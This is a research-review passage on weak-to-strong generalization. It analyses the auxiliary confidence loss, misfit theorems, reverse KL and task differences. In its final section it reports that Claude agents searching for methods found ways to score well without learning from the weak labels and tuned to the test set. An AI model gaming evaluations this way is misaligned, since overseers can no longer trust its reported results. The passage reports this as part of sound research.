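Early stopping limits how long a student trains on its supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues had more success on language tasks by changing the training target. Their auxiliary confidence loss adds a term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the weak labels. When the gap between supervisor and student was widest, the loss more than tripled the median PGR. Later experiments on open models found much smaller effects, and no existing theory predicts when the loss will help or by how much.

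### A mixed target

On a yes/no task, let *w* be the probability that the supervisor gives to "yes" and *s* the probability that the student gives to it. The student's hardened answer *h* is 1 if *s* is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The loss is

(1 − α) · CE(s, w) + α · CE(s, h)

where CE(s, w) is the cross-entropy of the student's prediction against the weak label. In cross-entropy, the label only supplies the weights on the logarithms of the student's probabilities, so averaging two labels also averages their losses. The formula is therefore equal to

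CE(s, (1 − α)w + αh)

which is ordinary training on a mixture of the weak label and the student's own answer.

Suppose the weak label is 0.3, the student's probability is 0.8 and the threshold is 0.5. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logit (the student's score before the sigmoid converts it into a probability) is the student's probability minus the target. In ordinary training this is 0.8 − 0.3 = +0.5. Training moves the logit against the gradient, so the student's probability falls towards the weak label. With the auxiliary loss, the student's prediction is rounded to 1 because 0.8 is above the threshold. If *α* = 0.75, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825 and the gradient becomes −0.025, so the student's probability rises slightly, away from the weak label.

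In the OpenAI experiments, *α* rose steadily from 0 to its maximum over the first 20% of training. The maximum was 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

Burns and colleagues set the threshold to the median of each batch, rather than fixing it at 0.5, so that exactly half of the hardened answers were "yes". With a fixed threshold and *α* = 0.75, a student that answered "yes" to everything would have a target of at least 0.75 on every question, so training would not push it toward answering "no". The median threshold prevents this but introduces some errors. Batches of 32 questions from a balanced dataset rarely contain exactly 16 whose answer is "yes", so even a student that ranked every question correctly would get about two of its 32 hardened answers wrong on average.

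### Stable disagreements

Take one question on which the student's prediction can change without affecting any others, and keep the threshold at 0.5. If the student's answer is "yes", its target is (1 − *α*)*w* + *α*. The student will keep answering "yes" if this target is above 0.5, which requires

w > (0.5 − α) / (1 − α)

With *α* = 0.25, the disagreement lasts only if the supervisor gives "yes" a probability above one third. With *α* = 0.5, any probability above zero is enough. With *α* = 0.75, the disagreement can last even when the supervisor is certain of "no", and the student's probability of "yes" then settles at 0.75.

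The final answer then depends on the student's initial prediction. With a weak label of 0.3 and *α* = 0.75, a student that starts at 0.8 ends at 0.825, but one that starts at 0.4 ends at 0.075. The warm-up gives the weak labels some time to influence the student before its disagreements with them become stable. For a label of 0.3, this happens once *α* passes 0.29, which takes about 8% of training if the maximum is 0.75. For a label of 0, it takes about 13%.

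When two models disagree on a yes/no question, one of them is right, so preserving every disagreement helps only if the student is already more accurate than its supervisor. Otherwise it preserves the student's mistakes. Even a student with every answer reversed would be stable at *α* = 0.75, so the weak labels have to move the student toward correct answers early in training.

A real network uses the same weights for every question, so training it on its own answer to resolve one disagreement also changes its answers to similar questions. These changes can correct mistakes or spread them.

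### Results in the OpenAI experiments

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR over 22 language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. On many datasets, the student recovered almost all of the strong ceiling's performance. Burns and colleagues tuned their methods on smaller models and eight of the datasets. They held out the full GPT-4 model and most of the other datasets, so tuning alone probably didn't produce the jump.

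Smaller students did slightly worse with the loss than without it. The loss also failed to improve performance, or made it worse, on some datasets, for example when the supervisor and student were close in size or when larger models did worse than smaller ones even when trained on true labels.

Where the auxiliary confidence loss worked, students repeated fewer of their supervisor's errors. In a few settings, students matched the true labels more often than the supervisor's labels they were trained on. On yes/no questions, this happens exactly when a student repeats fewer than half of its supervisor's errors. The loss also reduced overfitting to the weak labels, so the exact stopping point mattered less than in ordinary training.

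The loss mostly failed when the prompt contained the supervisor's answer. Average PGR was 0.046 ± 0.108, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks, although a few tasks still showed a clear gain. The stability calculation suggests why. A student that can read the weak label in the prompt may learn to copy it during the warm-up, while *α* is still small. Its hardened answers then match the supervisor's, and the added term makes it more confident in the copied answers.

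### Smaller effects on open models

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested the loss in 2024 with a Qwen1.5 supervisor of 0.5 billion parameters and a Llama 3 student of 8 billion. The group trained the student with LoRA for up to three passes over the data, with *α* = 0.5. It measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random "yes" example above a random "no" example.

The confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets where the models' scores left room for improvement. If the two losses were equally good, the confidence loss would win on 16 or more datasets by chance about 1.3% of the time. But two tests that also account for the size of the differences gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079. The margins on the five datasets where the confidence loss did worse must therefore have been fairly large compared with those on the 16 where it did better,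 and its average benefit is uncertain.

This is only a weak test of the 2023 result. EleutherAI estimated where its models would fall on the OpenAI team's plots and found that the loss had made little difference in that part of OpenAI's results either. According to the documentation for the code that Burns and colleagues released, the code also gives results qualitatively similar to the paper's when the gaps in model size are large and multiple random seeds are used.

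*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) used the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student with two supervisors. It based its training on the OpenAI code and its default settings. The table also includes reverse KL, the loss KL(*s* ‖ *w*) that Mulgund and Pabbaraju's theorem requires.

| Supervisor and dataset | PGR, ordinary training | PGR, confidence loss | PGR, reverse KL |
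|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 0.04 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 1.8B, SciQ | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 1.8B, BoolQ | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 1.8B, CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.31 |

Average PGR under ordinary training was 0.26, close to the 0.25 reported in 2023 for the largest gap. The confidence loss raised it only to 0.32. The average benefit was smaller with the weaker supervisor (0.02) than with the stronger one (0.10), whereas in 2023 it was larger with weaker supervisors. Three datasets are too few to establish a trend, but no increase in the table is close to the 2023 rise from 0.25 to 0.8.

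The GPT-2 results fit the stability calculation well. The supervisor was about 65% accurate on both SciQ and BoolQ (a set of yes/no reading questions). Ordinary training brought the student to 78% on SciQ but only 66% on BoolQ. The confidence loss raised accuracy by about four points on SciQ, where the student's own answers were much better than the labels, and lowered it by almost four points on BoolQ, where they were hardly better.

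Lang, Huang and Li trained a classifier to predict whether the student could answer a question. They used the student's own answer when the classifier's score was high, and a smoothed version of the weak label otherwise. This beat the confidence loss in all six comparisons and raised the BoolQ result from −0.11 to 0.15. The comparisons aren't quite fair, because the classifier learned from true labels on other datasets. They still suggest that the confidence loss does harm when the student relies on its own answers to questions it can't answer correctly.

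The loss can also suppress what the student should learn from the supervisor. Somerstep and colleagues could not change the training loss of GPT-4o-mini, so they approximated the method by giving each training question two answers, one from the weak supervisor and one from the strong model. The resulting student was more accurate than one trained only on the weak answers, but it learned less of the intended style. They had expected this, because in their theory the method amounts to a stronger pull towards the pretrained model.

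Their formula also implies that the pull can be too strong. In the earlier example with two concepts, the student's error was 0.275 when it ended halfway between the pretrained model and the supervisor. Giving the pretrained model three quarters of the weight raises the error to 0.344, which is still below the supervisor's 0.4. However, the pull in this theory is towards a fixed model, whereas the confidence loss pulls the student towards its own current answers.

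### The misfit theorem with a moving target

The misfit theorem assumes that the student is the closest available function to the supervisor. Charikar and colleagues point out that their training objective has no regularization term, so the theorem does not cover the confidence loss. More fundamentally, the confidence loss mixes the supervisor's labels with the student's own hardened answers, so the training target changes whenever one of those answers does.

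In the example, the student ended at 0.825 with a weak label of 0.3, so its misfit in squared error is 0.28. If the true answer is "yes", the supervisor's error is 0.49 and the student's is 0.03, a gain of 0.46, which exceeds the misfit. If the true answer is "no", the misfit is the same, but the supervisor's error is 0.09 and the student's is 0.68. Under ordinary training, the theorem's assumptions guarantee that misfit indicates improvement, but the confidence loss can produce misfit whether or not the student improves.

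We can partly repair the theorem for squared error. Suppose training settles at a point where the hardened answers no longer change, so the mixed target *q* is fixed. If the student's set is convex and contains the true answers *g*, the convexity step in the original proof applies to *q* in place of *w*, and the average of (*g* − *s*)(*s* − *q*) cannot be negative. Writing *s* − *q* as (1 − *α*)(*s* − *w*) + *α*(*s* − *h*) and rearranging gives

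d(s, g) ≤ d(w, g) − d(s, w) − (2α / (1 − α)) · A

where *A* is the average of (1 − *c*)(*r* − *c*). Here *c* is the probability that the student gives to its own hardened answer, and *r* is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

If the student is well calibrated, so that it is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident, *A* is zero and the original guarantee holds unchanged. The guarantee is stronger if the student is underconfident and weaker if it is overconfident. Even slight overconfidence can matter, because *A* is multiplied by 6 when *α* = 0.75. A student that is always 80% confident but only 70% accurate has *A* = −0.02, which raises the limit on its error by 0.12.

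This version makes the testable prediction that the loss should be safest for students that are not overconfident. But it still assumes convexity and realizability, which are doubtful for full fine-tuning. It also takes the end point as given, although many end points can be stable and the theorem doesn't determine which one training will reach.

### Reverse KL

*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) independently proves Mulgund and Pabbaraju's inequality for classification, under much the same assumptions, and uses it to argue for training with reverse KL. With the more usual forward KL, the same proof leaves a remainder term that could be positive or negative.

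The paper also extends the result to reverse cross-entropy, which is the reverse KL divergence plus the student's entropy (a measure of how uncertain its predictions are). The extended bound has an extra term of log *k* for *k* classes. With two classes, this term is log 2, or about 0.69, which equals the loss from always answering "50%". The extension therefore guarantees very little, although the paper treats the term as negligible in this case.

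Like the confidence loss, reverse KL pulls less on a student that is already confident. With a weak label of 0.3 and a student at 0.99, the gradient on the logit is 0.69 under ordinary training and 0.05 under reverse KL, but the reverse KL gradient still points towards the supervisor. The next table shows the prediction a student would reach on a single question with a weak label of 0.3 if nothing else constrained it. The last two rows use *α* = 0.75 and a threshold of 0.5. The entropy penalty replaces CE(*s*, *h*) in the confidence loss with the student's entropy.

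| Training loss | Student starts at 0.8 | Starts at 0.55 | Starts at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Reverse KL | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Reverse cross-entropy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy with entropy penalty | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Confidence loss | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.075 |

A student trained with reverse KL eventually copies the supervisor if it can, and one trained with reverse cross-entropy adopts the supervisor's answer with complete certainty. Neither loss makes a disagreement between student and supervisor stable. The auxiliary confidence loss does, so theorems about the other two losses don't explain it.

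In practice, reverse KL may help for similar reasons, since training usually ends long before the student has copied everything. In Lang, Huang and Li's experiments, it beat ordinary training in all six comparisons. Its average PGR of 0.33 was about the same as the confidence loss's, but its gains were more even and it did no harm on BoolQ. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* reports that, with Pythia models, reversed losses beat the usual ones in only 7 of 12 settings.

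The same paper combined the two ideas by replacing the ordinary cross-entropy term in the confidence loss with the reversed one. On harmlessness data with GPT-2 models, the confidence loss slightly improved the students, and the replacement consistently improved them further. These experiments used *α* = 0.2 to limit the noise from small batches. With this *α* and a fixed threshold of 0.5, a disagreement is stable only if the supervisor gives the student's answer a probability above 0.375, so the results provide little evidence about students that keep disagreeing with a confident supervisor.

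Longer training would distinguish the two explanations. If a weaker pull explains the gain, students under both losses should drift back to the supervisor as they see more weak labels. If stable disagreements explain it, students trained with the confidence loss should keep their gain much longer than students trained with reverse KL.

### Entropy

The confidence loss is closely related to entropy minimization, an older method from semi-supervised learning that trains a model to make confident predictions on unlabelled data. Xu and colleagues give a theoretical reason why this might help. In one version of their guarantee, the misfit is KL(*s* ‖ *w*), which equals the reverse cross-entropy minus the student's entropy. If the cross-entropy stays the same, a more confident student has a larger misfit and therefore a larger guaranteed gain.

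But greater confidence can increase the guarantee's error term by moving the student's log-probabilities away from the average over its possible supervisors. Entropy also doesn't depend on whether an answer is right, so a student that is 99% sure of a wrong answer has the same entropy as one that is 99% sure of the right one. The theory gives a reason to expect some benefit from confidence, but it doesn't explain why the benefit is large for one pair of models and negative for another.

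Experiments so far suggest that confidence alone is not enough. Burns and colleagues tried an entropy loss and a similar loss that pushed probabilities away from 0.5. Both helped in early tests with linear probes, but under fine-tuning they generally did worse than the main confidence loss. EleutherAI found no convincing benefit from an entropy penalty.

The gradients differ most for hesitant students:

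| Student's probability of "yes" | Push towards "yes" from hardened answer | Push towards "yes" from entropy penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

An entropy penalty hardly affects a student that is 55% sure, so a contrary weak label can still change its answer. The confidence loss pushes the same student strongly toward its hardened answer. The difference is even clearer when the weak label is a definite "no". At *α* = 0.75, a student trained with the confidence loss can keep disagreeing with such a label, but one trained with the entropy penalty can't.

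A good comparison would record which questions the student was unsure about at the end of the warm-up and track its answers to them until the end of training. If entropy minimization explains the effect, most of the gain should come from questions the student was already fairly confident about. If hardening itself matters, the student should also keep many of its correct answers to the questions it was unsure about.

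### Self-training

In self-training, a model learns from its own predictions. Burns and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this can reduce the bias a model inherits from its supervisor. The theory behind some of that work assumes a form of expansion, meaning that wrongly labelled inputs have enough correctly labelled neighbours. If most of the student's answers in a neighbourhood are right, learning from them can correct the rest.

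This predicts that the loss helps when the student's early answers are mostly right and similar questions share an answer, and hurts when the student's mistakes are concentrated in particular kinds of questions. The prediction agrees with the large benefit for the most capable students, the slight harm to small ones, and the contrast between SciQ and BoolQ.

The 2023 figures also provide a rough test of whether the student keeps learning from its own answers or only preserves its good early ones. If the loss only preserved early answers, it should do about as well as ordinary training stopped at the best moment. For large gaps in model size, stopping at that moment would have added about 0.15 to the PGR, raising it from 0.25 to about 0.4 for the largest gap. With the confidence loss, the PGR reached nearly 0.8. This suggests that most of the improvement came from further learning rather than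 from avoiding the later decline, though the comparison is only approximate because the medians cover different sets of model pairs.

EleutherAI, however, found no consistent benefit from a more direct kind of self-training. It used the trained student to relabel the student's own training data, trained a fresh copy of the student on the new labels, and repeated the process. The models were in the size range where the confidence loss has little effect, so the experiment would be worth repeating with a much larger gap between supervisor and student.

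The existing theorems also don't cover this loss. Those for self-training generally require the student to give neighbouring inputs the same answer, and the confidence loss has no term that compares neighbours. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan's bound on the student's error rises as the student disagrees more with the weak labels. The confidence loss increases this disagreement, so it weakens their guarantee unless it also makes the student more consistent across neighbouring inputs. Nobody seems to have measured whether it does.

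A simple experiment would be to save the student's hardened answers at the end of the warm-up and use them unchanged for the rest of training. The target would then be fixed, as the misfit theorem requires. If the student did as well as before, a theory with a fixed target might be enough, provided it could predict the early answers. If the student did much worse, the continual updating must be important.

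A second experiment would start several copies of the same student at different levels of accuracy and train them all on the same weak labels. Under ordinary training, the copies should end up with fairly similar accuracy. If the confidence loss works through stable disagreements, training with it should preserve or widen the differences in accuracy.

### The assumption of balanced classes

The median threshold gives the student information about the balance of answers that the weak labels may lack. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for 50 of 100 questions, but the supervisor answers "yes" to 70. At least 20 of those answers must be wrong. The threshold always hardens half of the student's answers to "no", so the resulting target corrects for this bias even if the student can't identify which labels are wrong.

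If this were the main source of the benefit, the loss should help most when the supervisor or the ordinary student favours one class. Using a fixed threshold should remove most of the improvement, and simply adjusting the ordinary student's final threshold should produce much the same improvement as the loss. Forcing an even split on data with unequal classes should make results worse.

Burns and colleagues found that balancing had a small or neutral effect for most datasets and model pairs, though it made a significant difference in a few. This is fairly strong evidence that balancing doesn't explain the typical improvement. The method may still need balancing to work reliably, since they also report negative results for their other confidence losses when the classes were very unequal or when they left out balancing.

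AUC depends only on how a model ranks the examples, so it doesn't change if the model becomes equally more inclined to answer "yes" to all of them. EleutherAI's AUC figures would therefore leave out most of any benefit from balancing, while the OpenAI team's accuracy figures would include it. Reporting both metrics, with and without the median threshold, would show how much of the difference between the two sets of results comes from the choice of metric.

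### How much the theories explain

Self-training is the most convincing explanation of the confidence loss, because it accounts for why the loss helps capable students and harms weak ones. Reverse KL and entropy minimization describe related losses with different end points. The class-balance prior seems to matter only in some cases. The repaired misfit theorem can bound the student's error after training, but only if true labels are available to check its calibration.

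None of these accounts predicts a PGR of 0.8 for GPT-4 or 0.32 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. To predict these values, a theory would need to establish how accurate the student is when *α* becomes large and how its answers to some questions then change its answers to others. Both depend on how the representation changes during full fine-tuning. Existing theorems either hold the representation fixed or describe its changes only in very small models.

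## Differences between language tasks, chess and reward modelling

The effect of weak-to-strong training depends on the task as well as on the models and the loss. Burns and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels for language tasks, chess and reward modelling, and found such different results that they listed the contrast between language datasets and reward modelling as an open question.

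### The 2023 results

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and their pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude.

| | Language datasets | Chess puzzles | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical PGR | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, and sometimes above 0.4 when student and supervisor are close in size | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 |
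| PGR as the student grows | Rises | Falls | Changes little |

The language figures are medians over 22 datasets, whereas the chess figures come from a single dataset and the reward modelling figures from a single data mixture. Results varied a lot between the language datasets, and on some of them larger models did worse than smaller ones even with true labels. The medians don't show this variation.

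PGR can fall even as the gain over the supervisor grows. In the image experiment with AlexNet as supervisor, the first student had a PGR of 0.58 and the second 0.42, but the second gained more (7.6 points against 4.1). Its PGR was lower because its ceiling was 18.3 points above the supervisor, compared with 7.1 for the first. In chess, by contrast, the gain itself seems to have stalled when the supervisor was very weak, since accuracy stayed roughly flat as student size increased.

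### Differences in the training procedure

The three experiments differed in much more than subject matter, so they can't isolate the effect of the task.

| | Language datasets | Chess puzzles | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model produces | A yes/no classification | The best next move, written as text | A score for each of two responses, to predict which one people prefer |
| Weak labels | Soft | Hard | Soft |
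| Passes over the data | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Early stopping | Yes, on held-out weak labels | No | No |
| Examples per training step | 32 | 32 | 220 |
| Output layer | New, with two outputs | Unchanged | New, with one output |

Chess students had the most opportunity to learn their supervisors' mistakes, because they made five passes over the training data and never stopped early. This might explain some of the poor chess results, but it can't explain reward modelling, where students made only one pass. Early stopping also has too small an effect to explain the contrast with the language tasks, where the team's stopping rule raised PGR by only about 0.05.

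The number of possible answers may matter more. A student that rejects a wrong label on a yes/no question is automatically right, but in chess it must also find the best move among perhaps thirty legal ones. Suppose a supervisor gets 40 of 100 questions right, and its student keeps those 40 answers but rejects 20 of the 60 wrong ones, so the two agree on 80 questions. The student gets 60 right if the questions are yes/no, but only 45 if they are chess puzzles and it finds the best move in a quarter of the 20 cases where it disagrees.

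This could explain a puzzling result. Students agreed less with their supervisors as they got larger in chess, as they did on the language tasks, so the larger chess students were not copying more. They may have chosen different moves from their supervisors, but not the correct ones often enough.

Hard labels also discard information. A supervisor might give the best move a probability of 0.3 and a wrong move 0.4, but the label records only the wrong move. A fairly easy test would be to turn chess into a yes/no task ("is this the best move?") with soft labels and two passes. If PGR then rose with student size, the format would explain much of the difference.

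### Knowledge from pretraining

The largest models needed little teaching to do the language tasks. Burns and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting on seven of these tasks, using true labels. Prompting worked poorly for most model sizes, but for the largest models, a prompt with five worked examples did about as well as fine-tuning on many tasks. When the five examples had weak labels, prompting the largest models matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels. The labels may therefore have done little more than show the models which task to do.

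In chess, such knowledge wasn't enough. The pretraining data included games between players rated 1800 or higher, in the same notation as the puzzles, and larger models solved more puzzles without any fine-tuning. But some students with much weaker supervisors ended up less accurate than the same model before fine-tuning, a drop that PGR doesn't reveal. These students had the knowledge, but training on weak labels made them use it less.

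One possible reason is that game records contain the moves people played, which are often not the best. A model that predicts them must allow for different standards of play, and weak labels may push it towards weaker play. Wrong labels may not be the only cause, since fine-tuning on correct answers to easy puzzles also did not improve results on the hardest puzzles.

For reward modelling, the team tested the role of prior knowledge by giving the students more of it. The students were base models, which had learned to predict text but had no training as assistants, so the qualities of a good response may not have been prominent in their representations. Before weak training, the team fine-tuned the students, without preference labels, to predict the text of the conversations and all the candidate responses, including the ones people had ranked worst.

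The extra step also improved the ceiling models, so the team recalculated PGR against the higher ceiling. PGR still rose by 10 to 20 percentage points, and it also rose when the supervisors had received the same extra training. This is better evidence than a comparison between tasks, because the team changed the suspected cause and kept the task the same. The evidence is still imperfect, because some of the responses may have come from people or stronger models, and the student could have learned from them. Even with the best stopping time, most of the gap remained.

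*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* suggests a way to measure what a student knows before weak training. Lang, Huang and Li trained a classifier on one science dataset to predict whether the student can answer a question, and it kept some of its accuracy on reading comprehension, common sense and mathematics. Averaging its predictions over a new task would give a rough estimate of the student's knowledge, although the estimate is less reliable the more the task differs from the science dataset.

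### Noise in human preferences

People often disagree about which of two responses is better, so the "true" labels in reward modelling are themselves noisy. This is an appealing explanation for the low PGR, but purely random noise in the test labels cancels out. If a share *ρ* of them is flipped at random, a model with accuracy *a* appears to have accuracy

ρ + (1 − 2ρ)a

Both the numerator and the denominator of PGR then shrink by the factor 1 − 2*ρ*. For example, accuracies of 60%, 65% and 80% for supervisor, student and ceiling give a PGR of 0.25. With 20% of test labels flipped, the accuracies become 56%, 59% and 68%, and the PGR is still 0.25. However, the noise makes PGR harder to measure, because the same sampling error is larger relative to the reduced gap.

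Consistent habits among the raters, such as favouring a certain length or layout, are a more plausible cause. The ceiling model can learn these habits from the true labels. The student can learn them only as far as the weak labels reflect them, since nothing in pretraining identifies the habits of this particular group of raters. The student therefore has little chance of recovering the part of the ceiling model's performance that depends on them.

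Evidence from public datasets indirectly supports this. In tests by Le and colleagues, students with ordinary weak training fell an average of 6.4 points short of the ceiling on unfamiliar datasets. Only 1.2 of those points came from using weak labels, and the rest remained when the models trained on true labels. Evidently, knowing what one dataset's raters prefer is not enough to predict what another's will prefer. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and response style, so raters' habits are not the only possible cause.

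### Training through intermediate sizes

Bootstrapping replaces one large step in model size with several small ones. The smallest model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels new data for the next, and so on up to the largest. In chess, Burns and colleagues used two intermediate models and a fresh set of 50,000 puzzles for each step. PGR improved, especially for the largest students, and accuracy kept rising with student size instead of levelling off. In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

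If the current supervisor has accuracy *s*, the next model has ceiling *c*, and the step has a PGR of *r*, the next model reaches an accuracy of *s* + *r*(*c* − *s*). Suppose four models of increasing size would score 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% if trained on true labels.

| PGR of each step | PGR of three steps together |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 |
| 0.4 | 0.61 |

In chess, the performance gap recovered (PGR) was up to about 0.4 for small steps but near zero for the largest direct steps, so there was a lot to gain from replacing a large step with several small ones. On language tasks, the direct step already did well, and three steps with a PGR of 0.3 each would only match one step with a PGR of 0.5.

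Reward modelling fits less well. If every step had a PGR of 0.1, three steps should nearly double the PGR, but the team saw no improvement. A step probably recovers less when its supervisor is a weakly trained student. Some of that supervisor's mistakes come from the first model in the chain, and each later model can learn them too.

### Overlap between easy and hard patterns

Shin, Cooper and Sala, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, look for the explanation in the data. They divide inputs by whether they contain an easy pattern that both models can use, a hard pattern that only the student can use, or both. The weak supervisor labels inputs fairly accurately if they contain the easy pattern and unreliably if they contain only the hard one. The student can therefore learn the hard pattern only from inputs that contain both, whose share of the data is called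 the overlap density. It can then apply the hard pattern to inputs where the supervisor fails.

For example, a film review that contains both "terrible" and heavy sarcasm gets the right label because of "terrible", and a capable student can learn from it what sarcasm implies. If no review contained both, the student would see sarcasm only with unreliable labels.

Their theorem adapts the expansion condition of Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan. For inputs of one class that contain only the hard pattern, it gives

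student's error ≤ D + ε₂ − 2cε₂(1 − A − R)

Here *ε₂* is the supervisor's error on these inputs and *D* is the share of them on which the student disagrees with the weak label. Among correctly labelled overlap inputs, *A* is the share on which the student disagrees with the label and *R* is the share on which the student isn't robust. The constant *c* measures how well the overlap inputs connect to the mislabelled hard ones. If *ε₂* and *D* are both 0.4, *A* and *R* are 0.05 and *c* is 0.9, the student's error is at most 0.15. If *c* is 0.5, the limit rises to 0.44, which is above the supervisor's error of 0.4, so the theorem no longer guarantees an improvement. The overlap density does not appear in the bound and matters only in the separate argument that the student needs enough overlap inputs to learn the hard pattern.

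Real data doesn't come with these categories, so Shin and colleagues estimate them in two steps:

1. Inputs on which the supervisor has low confidence count as hard-only.
2. Among the rest, inputs whose representation is similar to that of some hard-only input count as overlap.

They tested the idea on 19 language datasets, using the same pair of models as EleutherAI. For each dataset, they built training sets with shares of overlap inputs from 0% to 100%. The student's accuracy generally rose with that share. It approached the ceiling on some datasets and stayed close to the supervisor's accuracy on others. Some datasets had too few overlap inputs for the method to work.

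These experiments are only weak evidence about differences between tasks. They changed the overlap within each dataset but did not test whether datasets with more natural overlap have higher PGRs. The selection method is also a confounder, because overlap inputs come from those on which the supervisor is confident, so a training set with more of them probably has more accurate labels. The students were also linear probes, so the hard patterns had to be present already in the frozen features.

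Later work supports the mechanism more than the measure. The theory of Oh and colleagues relies on the same kind of overlap. In their theory, doubling the overlap share helps as much as quadrupling the data when data is scarce. In 2026, one of the AI agents in the experiment by Wen and colleagues produced a method called Overlap Density, which reached a PGR of 0.75 on chat preferences. The method favours examples whose weak label is predictable from the student's representation and matches the labels of similar examples. Despite its name, it does not measure the same overlap, so its success provides little evidence about easy and hard patterns.

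### Reasoning, vision and preferences since 2025

In July 2025, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* still described weak-to-strong training on complex reasoning as largely unexplored. Results since then vary as much within a single subject as the 2023 results did between subjects.

In mathematics, Shi and colleagues found PGRs from 0.07 to 0.66 with ordinary training, depending on the benchmark and the pair of models. Their protocol differs from all three used in 2023 because the weak labels were written solutions and the supervisors were ready-made chat models that the team did not fine-tune on true labels.

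*DuaShepherd* (2025) found a clearer gain in reward modelling for mathematics. It made labels by multiplying the scores of two models, one for whether a step of a solution is correct and one for whether the step is likely to lead to the right answer. Choosing among candidate solutions directly by the multiplied scores gave 49.8% accuracy on a set of 500 problems, while a 72-billion-parameter student trained on such labels reached 56.2%. We can't calculate a PGR because there was no ceiling model, but the result shows that reward models can gain more than a little from weak labels.

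What a model can do before training also seems to matter in reinforcement learning. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compares models trained with few examples, noisy rewards or rewards that need no true answers. Some models kept improving on both the training reward and other problems, while others quickly reached the maximum reward by memorising. The best predictor of which models kept improving was how well their reasoning steps supported their final answers before reinforcement learning, whereas the variety of their answers was not predictive. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on written-out reasoning, together with further pretraining, made it succeed in all three settings where it had previously failed.

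Other recent methods for reasoning avoid weak answers altogether. *Allspark* (2026) describes several that transfer the change that reinforcement learning made to the weak model. One of them rewards the strong student's response *y* with

log p_after(y) − log p_before(y)

where the two probabilities are the weak model's before and after its own reinforcement learning. A bad habit that the weak model had to the same degree before and after cancels out, whereas ordinary weak labels would pass it on. The student can still learn any new habit that the weak model picked up.

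In vision, the result depends heavily on the data. In experiments by Jeon and colleagues, the gain almost vanished when the images differed from those the supervisor was trained on.

Preference data shows the most variation. Le and colleagues trained students on six public datasets with ordinary weak labels. The gap in the table is the difference between supervisor and ceiling performance, calculated from their gains and PGRs. Gaps and gains are in percentage points.

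| Dataset | Llama gap | Llama gain | Llama PGR | Qwen gap | Qwen gain | Qwen PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 5.31 | 1.71 | 0.32 | 3.49 | −3.06 | −0.88 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 3.17 | 3.13 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 1.73 |
| UltraFeedback | 2.37 | 1.74 | 0.73 | 0.46 | −0.41 | −0.89 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 2.52 | 3.09 | 1.23 | 0.92 | 1.48 | 1.61 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 3.36 | 4.91 | 1.46 | 0.08 | 0.82 | About 10 |
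| RAIL | 1.85 | 1.03 | 0.56 | 2.67 | −0.51 | −0.19 |

Many of the extreme PGRs result from dividing by a tiny performance gap. For example, a PGR of 10 on PKU-SafeRLHF corresponds to a gain of less than one point. But the gains also differ in sign between the two model pairs on three of the six datasets, so a low PGR is not a fixed property of reward modelling.

The Llama student had already learned to follow instructions, unlike the base models of 2023. Its PGRs are much higher, as we would expect if familiarity with good responses helps. The Qwen results show that other factors matter too.

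### A search for methods by Claude agents

Wen and colleagues used the same pair of models and the same yes/no format for three tasks: judging which of two chat responses is better, whether a mathematical solution is correct and whether a program is correct. Most of the methods they tuned by hand had a PGR of around 0.2 on each task. The large differences between tasks seen in 2023 did not reappear, which is some evidence that format and procedure had contributed to them. However, Wen and colleagues had deliberately made all three tasks hard, and the tests included unfamiliar data.

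Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem. Each agent had its own computing environment, where it could propose ideas, write code and train models. The agents shared findings on a forum and submitted predictions to a server that returned only a PGR. They worked on the chat task for five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents progressed faster and reached a higher final PGR when each was assigned a different starting direction, because agents that chose their own soon converged on a few approaches, such as self-training.

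The team reserved mathematics and coding for testing whether the methods transferred, partly because the agents had found ways to score well on those tasks without learning from the weak labels. In mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was often correct. In coding, the agents could group programs by the model that had written them and work out which groups were usually right, or run the programs. The chat result of 0.97 may be somewhat inflated too, since unlimited submissions let the agents tune their methods to the test set.

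The best method generalized to both of the other tasks, though Anthropic reported a PGR in coding only half as high as in mathematics. The team could adjust the method's settings for each task but not the method itself. A second method worked in mathematics but failed in coding. It relied heavily on the student's answers before any training, which were much worse for code. This is some of the clearest evidence that prior knowledge causes differences between tasks, because the method and the models were the same in both cases.

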